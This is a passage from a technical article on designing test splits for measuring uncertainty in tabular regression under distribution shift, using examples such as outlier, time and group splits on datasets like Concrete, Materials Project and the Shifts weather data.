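Cluster splits avoid one weakness of isolation forests, which may leave a tight group of unusual rows in training. But removing a cluster at the edge of the data tests extrapolation, while removing one in the middle tests interpolation. An average score over all clusters mixes the two, so it helps to report each cluster's score along with its distance from the nearest training rows. The tester also chooses the number of clusters, and with many small clusters the result approaches that of a random split.

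A threshold on a physical variable is the easiest design to explain to an engineer. For example, the model trains on yachts up to a Froude number of 0.35 and has to predict faster ones. Lawal and colleagues used such thresholds for their hard shift. The threshold tests only one direction of change in one variable, so a good score on fast yachts doesn't show how well the model predicts unusual hulls. An outlier split is more useful when nobody knows in advance which variable will shift.

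A time split uses data from before a chosen date for training and later data for testing. It is the closest match to how a model will be used if it has to predict next month's data, because the test set includes whatever changed, whether in the inputs, their relation to the target, or both. But a rise in error is hard to diagnose, because covariate shift, conditional shift, and a month that is harder to predict can all cause one.

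In a time split, the first test rows may be almost copies of the last training rows, because consecutive readings from a sensor are often nearly identical. Leaving out a buffer of a few days or weeks between the training and test periods prevents this. A single test period also gives roughly one observation of how well the model predicts later data. A tester with three years of data can get up to 24 scores by training on the first year, testing on the next month, then extending the training data by a month and repeating. These scores give less information than 24 independent tests would, because neighbouring months resemble each other.

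### Artificial inputs from a box

A tester can also generate unfamiliar inputs by drawing each feature uniformly and independently from the range between its smallest and largest values, perhaps widened a little. This is easy and can produce any number of inputs.

The inputs have no targets, so the tester can't compute RMSE, NLL or coverage, and can only check whether the predicted uncertainty is higher than on ordinary inputs. Suppose the predicted standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2. That increase is about right if the typical error also doubles, far too small if the error grows tenfold, and unnecessary if the error stays the same, but the test gives the same result in all three cases.

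Diaz-Bone and colleagues avoided the problem by using a one-dimensional artificial function that they knew exactly. The training inputs formed three narrow clusters between 0 and 10, and the 250 test inputs were spread uniformly over the whole interval. The correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.60 for the cosine-wave version and 0.41 for the ensemble, whereas the ensemble's was higher on the UCI datasets. The artificial test probably favoured the cosine-wave version, because the function was a random draw from a Gaussian process, which is the kind of function the cosine waves approximate.

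Sampling uniformly from a box also produces strange inputs when there are several features. On Yacht, about three quarters of the draws have at least one of the six features in the top or bottom tenth of its range. Some draws describe impossible hulls, because the features are drawn independently even though a hull's length, width, depth and volume constrain one another. Other draws may land close to training rows and so not be unfamiliar. In the one-dimensional test, the clusters cover up to 6% of the interval, so about 15 of the 250 inputs may fall inside them.

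Some methods train on artificial inputs of this kind, for example by rewarding the members of an ensemble for disagreeing on them. Segonne and colleagues call it a strong assumption that uniform inputs capture the out-of-distribution region. They were discussing training, but the assumption is no safer in testing. Testing such a method on inputs drawn uniformly from a box is also circular, because the method was trained on the same kind of inputs.

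Invented inputs are much more useful if they can be labelled. The scramjet researchers could run their flow solver on any design, and a concrete laboratory could mix twenty unusual recipes. Without labels, the uniform box is a quick check for gross failures. If a model's uncertainty doesn't rise at all far outside the data, a more elaborate test is unnecessary.

### Labelling outliers within a random test set

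The last design keeps the random split. After testing, researchers label each test row as an outlier or an inlier and report the scores for each group separately. *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) did this on 12 datasets, with 56% of the rows for training, 24% for conformal calibration and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

Their method, also called CREDO, samples many plausible versions of a quantile network and lets the interval span nearly the whole range of their answers. A conformal correction then adjusts it to 90% coverage. An adaptive variant keeps more of the extreme answers where the nearest training rows are far away. To see whether the intervals respond to unusual inputs, Cabezas and colleagues divided the average interval length on outliers by the average length on inliers:

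| Dataset | CREDO | Adaptive CREDO | CQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1.09 | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| Red wine | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| Power plant | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| Protein | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Electric | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Homes | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.36 |

CQR (standard conformalised quantile regression) gave narrower intervals to unusual concrete mixes than to ordinary ones. On eight of the 12 datasets, one of the two CREDO variants had the highest ratio of the seven methods compared. This is a good result, but weaker than the paper's claim that both variants "consistently produce the highest ratios". The adaptive variant uses distances to training rows, which could give it an advantage with some outlier detectors, but the plain variant does nearly as well without using those distances.

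Cabezas and colleagues treat a higher ratio as better, but that is only true up to a point. If errors are 10% larger on outliers, the ideal ratio is about 1.1, and a ratio of 1.64 would mean that the intervals are far too wide on outliers or too narrow elsewhere. The ratio should therefore always be reported with the coverage on outliers. They report this coverage too, and found that CREDO's was closer to 90% than that of the other methods on most datasets.

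This test measures how well a model predicts examples of a rare kind, not a kind absent from training, because similar outliers stay in the training data. When a row for an unusual hull lands in the Yacht test set, on average about seven of the other 13 rows for that hull are in the training set.

Keeping the random split means that the usual repeats and error bars remain valid and the conformal guarantee still holds on average. Researchers who saved the predictions from an old random-split experiment can label the outliers without retraining any models. The scores on those outliers also serve as a control for an outlier split on the same dataset, if the training sets are the same size. Comparing the two separates the error caused by outliers being hard to predict from the error caused by their absence from training.

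### Choosing a split

Some deployed models face data that is unfamiliar in more than one way. A boatbuilder who wants to predict the resistance of a new hull at new speeds could train on 20 of the Yacht hulls at Froude numbers up to 0.35, and test on the other two hulls at higher Froude numbers. That leaves only eight test rows, so combined splits need either a large dataset or many repeats with different held-out groups.

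| Deployment question | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How well will the model do on more data from the same source? | Random split | Hides errors on unusual inputs in the average |
| How well will it do on rare cases of kinds it has already met? | Random split with labelled outliers | Similar cases remain in training |
| What if inputs are unusual in ways that nobody can name in advance? | Outlier split | Depends on the detector; mostly tests the edges |
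| What if conditions fall between those measured? | Gap split on the relevant feature | Removes a third of the data |
| What if inputs go beyond the measured range of a known variable? | Threshold split | Tests one direction only |
| Will it work for a new hull, patient or factory? | Group split, or clusters if no column identifies the groups | Needs many groups for a useful error bar |
| Can it find candidates with a more extreme target than any known? | Target-tail split | Penalises correct models if the target is noisy |
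| Will it still work next month? | Time split, repeated over several periods | Doesn't separate the causes of a rise in error |
| Does its uncertainty rise at all far from the data? | Uniform artificial inputs | Can't compare uncertainty with error without labels |

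## Where a constructed shift misleads

A model can do well on an outlier split because the held-out rows were easy to predict, or do badly because some of them contained typing errors. All the designs in the previous section carry risks of this kind, because each one uses existing rows as a stand-in for future data.

### Held-out data can be easy

Materials scientists often test a model by withholding every compound that contains a certain element from its training data. The test sounds hard, since a model tested on magnesium compounds was trained without any examples of magnesium bonding. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports over 700 tests that held out single elements, rows and columns of the periodic table, and classes of crystal symmetry, using three databases of calculated properties. The main target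 was formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements.

Most of the tests turned out to be easy. On the Materials Project, a database with 146,000 entries, the graph network ALIGNN had an $R^2$ above 0.95 for 85% of the held-out elements, and boosted trees did for 68%. The clearest failures were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine, $R^2$ was negative, meaning the predictions were worse than predicting the group's mean every time. ALIGNN's main error on hydrogen compounds was a systematic overestimate. Its predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, so they would have been of some use for ranking compounds.

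Li and colleagues explained the pattern by checking where the test compounds lie in the model's own representation of the data:

1. Take the vector of numbers that the trained network computes for each compound. (For tree models, take the input features, minus those that correlate strongly with others.)
2. Project these vectors onto a plane with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
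3. Fit a smooth density to the training points and read it off at each test point.
4. Count a test point as inside the training domain if the density there is above 0.001.

| Held-out group | Database | Share inside the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds of five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Compounds with an element from the fifth period | Materials Project | 93% |
| Magnesium compounds | JARVIS | 76% |
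| Oxygen compounds | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen compounds | OQMD | 13% |

Predictions had an $R^2$ close to 0 for the oxygen compounds outside the domain, but above 0.9 for some of those inside it. Earlier researchers had used the test on compounds with five or more elements to argue that large networks acquire a new ability to generalise. ALIGNN's error on those compounds was lower than on an ordinary random test set, so the test mostly measured interpolation. The 2025 journal version draws the same conclusion about most such tests.

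The threshold for calling a test "easy", an $R^2$ of 0.95, is generous, however. It leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.4% for ALIGNN on a random split, where its $R^2$ was 0.996. If the held-out energies vary as much as the rest, the RMSE at the threshold is 3.5 times that on the random split, and 95% intervals of unchanged width would cover only about 42% of the targets. Li and colleagues scored only point predictions, so a test they call easy could still be hard for uncertainty estimates.

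An outlier split should suffer less from this problem than a group split, because it selects rows for being unusual rather than for sharing a label. But the detector works on raw features, so it may select a concrete mix for its odd combination of additives even when the network has learned to rely on the ratio of water to cement, and that ratio is ordinary.

A similar check on Concrete takes a few minutes. The tester records the outputs of the network's last hidden layer and measures each row's average distance there to its ten nearest training rows. The threshold can be the distance that 95% of the in-distribution test rows stay below, which is easier to reuse on other datasets than 0.001, since that value depends on the scale of the UMAP plot. If the 103 held-out mixes resembled the in-distribution rows, about five would exceed the threshold. If only ten do, the network represents most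 of the held-out mixes much like its training data. The check can miss some failures. A network may ignore a feature that hardly varied in training, so a row with an extreme value of that feature can lie close to the training rows and still get a bad prediction. In the materials tests, average error tended to fall as density rose, but density was only a loose guide to the error on individual compounds.

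Learning curves offer a second check. More training data reduced the error on test groups inside the training domain, but helped little or did harm on groups outside it. On OQMD, increasing the training set from about 10,000 to a million compounds, none containing hydrogen, made the average error on hydrogen compounds five times as large. A tester can train on 185, 370 and 741 inliers and compare the errors on the two test sets. If both errors fall together, the held-out mixes are probably inside the training domain. The control that checks whether outliers are hard to predict or just missing from the training data is a more direct test, but it requires training on some outliers.

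### Deployment may change the relation itself

A features-only outlier split produces a pure covariate shift. In tabular data, the most damaging shifts in practice are often conditional, meaning that the relationship between features and target changes. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on one place or period and tested them on another, using US census records and traffic data. They found 169 pairs of training and test populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and used the method of Cai and colleagues to split each loss into the parts due to covariate and conditional shift. Conditional shift caused most of the loss in at least 80% of the pairs (the preprint gives 80% in one place and 87% in another).

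The table shows eight of their shifts. The last column is the $R^2$ of a straight line that predicts a model's accuracy on the new population from its accuracy on the old one, across 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each.

| Task and shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Conditional share of the loss | $R^2$, old to new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
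| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

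The researchers found so little natural covariate shift that they had to construct the last shift by changing the mix of ages. The two rows where covariate shift dominates also have the highest $R^2$, so ordinary accuracy is a fairly good guide to accuracy after a covariate shift but a poor one after most of the conditional shifts. The pattern is rough, though, because a larger conditional share doesn't go with a lower $R^2$ among the six conditional rows.

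The 80% is not an estimate of the share of deployments that will face conditional shift, because Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with large losses, most of their shifts were between places, and every task was a classification. The insurance data suggest that a model used in the same place a few years later may mostly face covariate shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) later extended the spatial evidence by evaluating methods on 7,650 natural shifts between places, again from census data. It attributes the prevalence of conditional shift in tables to missing variables and hidden confounders.

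The move from California to Puerto Rico shows how a missing variable can mislead. When Liu and colleagues added a census column on how well a person speaks English, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico but only from 81.7% to 81.8% in California. A team with only Californian data would have seen a gain of 0.1 points on a random split and might well have dropped the column. Liu and colleagues describe this case study as a heuristic illustration rather than a rigorous analysis.

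Conditional shift can also happen suddenly. When Lawal and colleagues followed their air-quality sensor month by month, the Gaussian process's 95% intervals covered between 69% and 74% of readings in every month from December to March. Four methods, including the Gaussian process, had covered 93% to 97% of held-out readings from before December. The relation between inputs and readings changed when winter began, so testing on the preceding months did not reveal the change.

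Nobody can detect this kind of shift from the inputs alone. A small labelled sample from the new population can reveal it, and Liu and colleagues conclude that even a little target data helps a lot. A concrete producer entering a new region, for example, might have a laboratory crush twenty local specimens. Without such a sample, the tester can create a conditional shift on purpose by holding out rows according to the value of a column that affects the target, such as curing temperature, and hiding that column from the model. Hiding the column is a mistake when the aim is a pure covariate shift, but here it shows how the model performs when an unrecorded factor changes.

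### Weather data with a natural shift

Few public regression datasets have a natural shift. The best-known tabular example is the weather part of the Shifts dataset (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021), which contains ten million rows from the weather service of Yandex, a Russian technology company. The task is to predict air temperature from 123 features drawn from weather stations and forecast models.

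The training rows run from September 2018 to early April 2019 and cover tropical, dry and mild temperate climates. The shifted test rows run from May to July 2019 and cover snowy and polar climates. An ensemble of ten boosted-tree models had an RMSE of 1.52 °C on ordinary test rows and 2.37 °C on shifted ones. A single model's RMSE was 1.60 °C and 2.60 °C, respectively, so combining models helped more under the shift.

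The shift is natural in that the measurements are real and unaltered, but Malinin and colleagues chose which climates and months to hold out, and they wanted a shift that would challenge models. They combined a group split with a time split. Temperatures in snowy and polar regions may also be harder for any model to forecast, so part of the increase from 1.52 to 2.37 could come from difficulty rather than shift. In this dataset, unlike in an outlier split, season and climate can change the relation between forecast and temperature as well as the inputs.

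Gustafsson and colleagues point out that the baseline study evaluates only ensembles and doesn't measure their calibration. RMSE rose by 56%, but this doesn't show whether the predicted variances grew to match.

### Anomalies that are mistakes

The air-quality sensor data use −200 for missing values. Lawal and colleagues removed every hour with such a value in the columns they used, which cut the dataset from 9,357 hours to 7,344. Without this step, an outlier detector would probably rank hours when the sensor had failed among the most anomalous, and they would fill the test set. Hours when only the reference instrument had failed have normal features, so a features-only detector would not flag them, and both the training and test sets would contain hours with a carbon monoxide target of −200.

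Most recording errors are less obvious than an impossible −200, but a few can still change which method scores better. Suppose two methods predict the same means for the 103 held-out concrete mixes, with a typical error of 1, but one always predicts $\sigma=1$ and the other $\sigma=2$. Suppose the test split also contains mixes whose cement content has a misplaced decimal point, which makes both methods miss by 10.

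| Mistyped rows among the 103 | NLL with $\sigma=1$ | NLL with $\sigma=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.10 |

A single typing error puts the second method ahead, even though that method differs only in being less confident everywhere. The error recorded ingredients that weren't in the mix, so no method could have predicted the mix's strength from them.

To see whether a few mistyped rows dominate the score, the tester can divide each held-out row's squared error by its predicted variance and check how much of the total comes from the worst rows. In this example, three mistyped mixes account for 75% of the total for either method. A row that every model predicts badly, whether tree, network or Gaussian process, may also be an error, although this can happen with real mixes too.

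Some rows look suspicious only after testing. To judge them fairly, the tester can shuffle the ten worst-predicted mixes with ten other held-out mixes and give all twenty to an expert on concrete, without saying which are which. The expert marks any row that can't be right, and the tester reports the scores with and without the marked rows.

Filtering by a rule is quicker but cruder. The materials databases that Li and colleagues used already excluded every compound with a formation energy above 5 eV per atom, presumably because such values often signal a failed calculation. A rule like this also removes genuine values above the limit, which a test of unusual cases should keep. The storm that never happened in the cyclone experiment shows that simulated data need the same care as measurements.

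If the data in deployment will also contain typing errors, the model's handling of them needs a separate test. The tester deliberately corrupts a few correct rows and checks whether the model's intervals widen or an input check rejects the corrupted rows.

### When the detector resembles the method

Some uncertainty methods are effectively anomaly detectors. In *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, Willimetz and Grajciar (2025) measure uncertainty by estimating how densely the training data surround a new arrangement of atoms. The method requires no ensemble, and they report that its estimates correlate well with the uncertainty an ensemble would give. A review, *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, describes a similar nearest-neighbour density that correlates with the errors of learned models of atomic forces.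 Density can therefore be a good uncertainty estimate, but a test that uses density to pick its outliers gives such methods an advantage.

Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 rows, a nearest-neighbour detector flags 100 rows in sparse regions and an isolation forest flags 100, with 30 rows in common. The model's RMSE is 3 on every row that either detector flags and 1 elsewhere. Method A predicts $\sigma=3$ on the rows that the nearest-neighbour detector flags and $\sigma=1$ on all others. Method B does the same for the rows that the isolation forest flags. Neither method is better.

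On a split made with the nearest-neighbour detector, model A has an NLL of 2.52 and model B has 4.55. On a split made with the isolation forest, the scores swap. The gap of 2.03 comes entirely from the choice of detector. The two detectors share 30 held-out rows. If they shared 80, the gap would be 0.58, so a reader needs to know the overlap.

Running the test twice with different detectors exposes this bias, but each run then trains on different rows. A neater design holds out every row that either detector flags, trains once on the rest, and reports separate scores for rows flagged by both detectors, only the first, and only the second. In the example, A and B tie overall on the 170 held-out rows and on the 30 shared rows, and the other two groups show what each method responds to. For Concrete, with 103 rows per detector and 30 in common, this would hold out 176 mixes and leave 854. Gaussian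 processes also widen their intervals with distance from the data, so they need this precaution as much as explicit density methods do.

The bias is worse if the tester scores how well the uncertainty picks out the held-out rows instead of how well it matches the errors. Malinin and colleagues compared several uncertainty measures from the same ensemble on the weather data, a real regression task. Two measures that capture only disagreement between the models separated shifted from ordinary rows with an AUC of 0.78 and 0.80, while total variance, which includes predicted noise, scored 0.66. But total variance was the best of the three at finding predictions with unacceptably large errors, scoring 52.4 out of 100 against 49.8 and 50.4. These differences are small and come without error bars, but choosing the measure that best detected shifted rows would have meant choosing one that was slightly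 worse at finding bad predictions.

### New rarities need not resemble old ones

An outlier split can only test on kinds of input that the dataset already contains. Materials databases show why this matters, because they keep growing. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) trained models on the 2018 version of the Materials Project and found that their predictions could be severely worse on compounds added by 2021, despite excellent benchmark scores. Yet models did well on most of the leave-one-element-out tests that the later study ran on a version of the same database. Removing a whole element sounds more drastic than waiting three years, but what matters is whether the new compounds lie near the old ones in the model's representation. (The two studies differ in more than the split, so this isn't a controlled comparison.)

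Sometimes the dataset lacks the relevant variation. Two columns of the Naval dataset never change, and Lawal and colleagues deleted them. If those quantities vary on another ship, no split of the existing rows can show what happens to the predictions. Nor can a split of the concrete data test a mix containing a new binder that has no column. The model would receive only the other eight inputs, which may all look normal, and predict the strength of a mix without that binder.

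Saving the anomaly detector and using it to score each new input in deployment helps somewhat, because the test result is relevant to inputs that resemble the held-out rows. But an isolation forest is a poor choice here because it never splits outside the range of its data. In the earlier example with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, a new value of 2,000 would follow the same path as 20 through every tree and get the same score. Distance to the nearest training row keeps growing as inputs move farther away, so it can show that an input lies far outside anything the test covered.

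### Tuning to a fixed split

Because the test rows of an outlier split hardly change between runs, researchers can easily overfit to them. Suppose a researcher tries 50 equally good configurations, and chance differences give their NLLs on the 103 mixes a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the 50 will look about 0.22 better than it is. The same overfitting happens more slowly across a field when every paper reports the same public split and only successful methods are published. Keeping the held-out rows out of tuning prevents this within a single project, but doesn't remove the influence of what researchers have already learned from other people's results on those rows.

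Malinin and colleagues provided two shifted sets, so a method tuned to the first still faces a somewhat different and harder shift in the second. The development set contains snowy climates from July and August, and the evaluation set contains snowy and polar climates from May to July. The ensemble's RMSE was 2.12 on the development set and 2.37 on the evaluation set.

With Concrete, one could rank the outliers and put every second one in a development set, which leaves about 51 for the final test and makes its standard error roughly 1.4 times as large. Near-identical mixes have to go in the same set. An easier way to check a published improvement is to rebuild the split with another detector. If the improvement disappears, it may have been specific to the original 103 outliers.

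### Do rankings carry over to natural shifts?

Many people use an outlier split to find out which method will perform best in deployment. This works only if methods that do well on the constructed shift also do well on natural shifts. No published study appears to have tested this for outlier splits on tabular regression, and the evidence from related problems is mixed at best.

One reason to doubt the result from a single constructed shift is that the best model can depend on which shift is used. In the materials tests, the random forest was the least accurate of five models on a random split of the Materials Project, but it came first or second when hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen was held out. A language model that read descriptions of the crystals came third on the random split and last on most of the held-out elements, perhaps because it treats each element's symbol as an unrelated word.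 When crystal symmetries were held out instead, the ranking was close to that on the random split.

In Lawal and colleagues' benchmark, the Gaussian processes had the best coverage under extrapolation but not on the air-quality sensor data. Liu and colleagues also found that the ranking of algorithms changed from one natural shift to another, so even a ranking measured on a natural shift may not hold on a different one.

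The severity of a constructed shift also doesn't reliably indicate how severe a real one will be. In the image benchmark of Gustafsson and colleagues, an ensemble's 90% intervals covered about 59% of targets on the artificial cell-counting shift. On satellite images, with different African countries in training and testing, the five standard methods covered between 82% and 89%. On tissue samples from other hospitals, most of them covered only 55% to 70%. Coverage on the artificial shift was within the range seen on the real ones, but it couldn't have shown which real shifts would be mild and which severe.

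The missing experiment is feasible. Using the weather data, a researcher could train a dozen methods on the original climates and months, rank them on a random split and on an outlier split, and check which ranking is closer to their ranking on the snowy and polar rows. With twelve methods, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so one dataset wouldn't settle the question. The main obstacle is finding suitable data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) describes a general lack of benchmarks with tabular shifts, with Shifts and its successor as a notable exception, and TableShift's own 15 tasks are all binary classification. Wild-Tab, a 2023 benchmark cited in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024), is another candidate for regression.

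### Why run the test anyway

An outlier split takes little work. For Concrete, it takes a few seconds of scoring, an hour of reading the flagged rows, and one more round of training. Every row in the split already has a measured strength. Making and testing 103 unusual mixes would take a laboratory at least a month, because concrete strength is usually measured after 28 days.

Covariate shift is also a serious problem on its own. Liu and colleagues constructed a shift from younger to older Californians, and their method detected no change in the relation between inputs and income. Accuracy still fell by 11.2 points, more than it fell from California to Puerto Rico.

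Most of the problems in this section make a good result hard to trust, but they cast less doubt on a bad one. If a model's 90% intervals cover only 42% of the held-out mixes, and someone has checked those mixes for errors, the model is overconfident about concrete that people have actually made. Averaging over a random split could have hidden this failure. The team can collect more data on such mixes, widen the intervals or decline to predict for them, even without knowing how common they will be.
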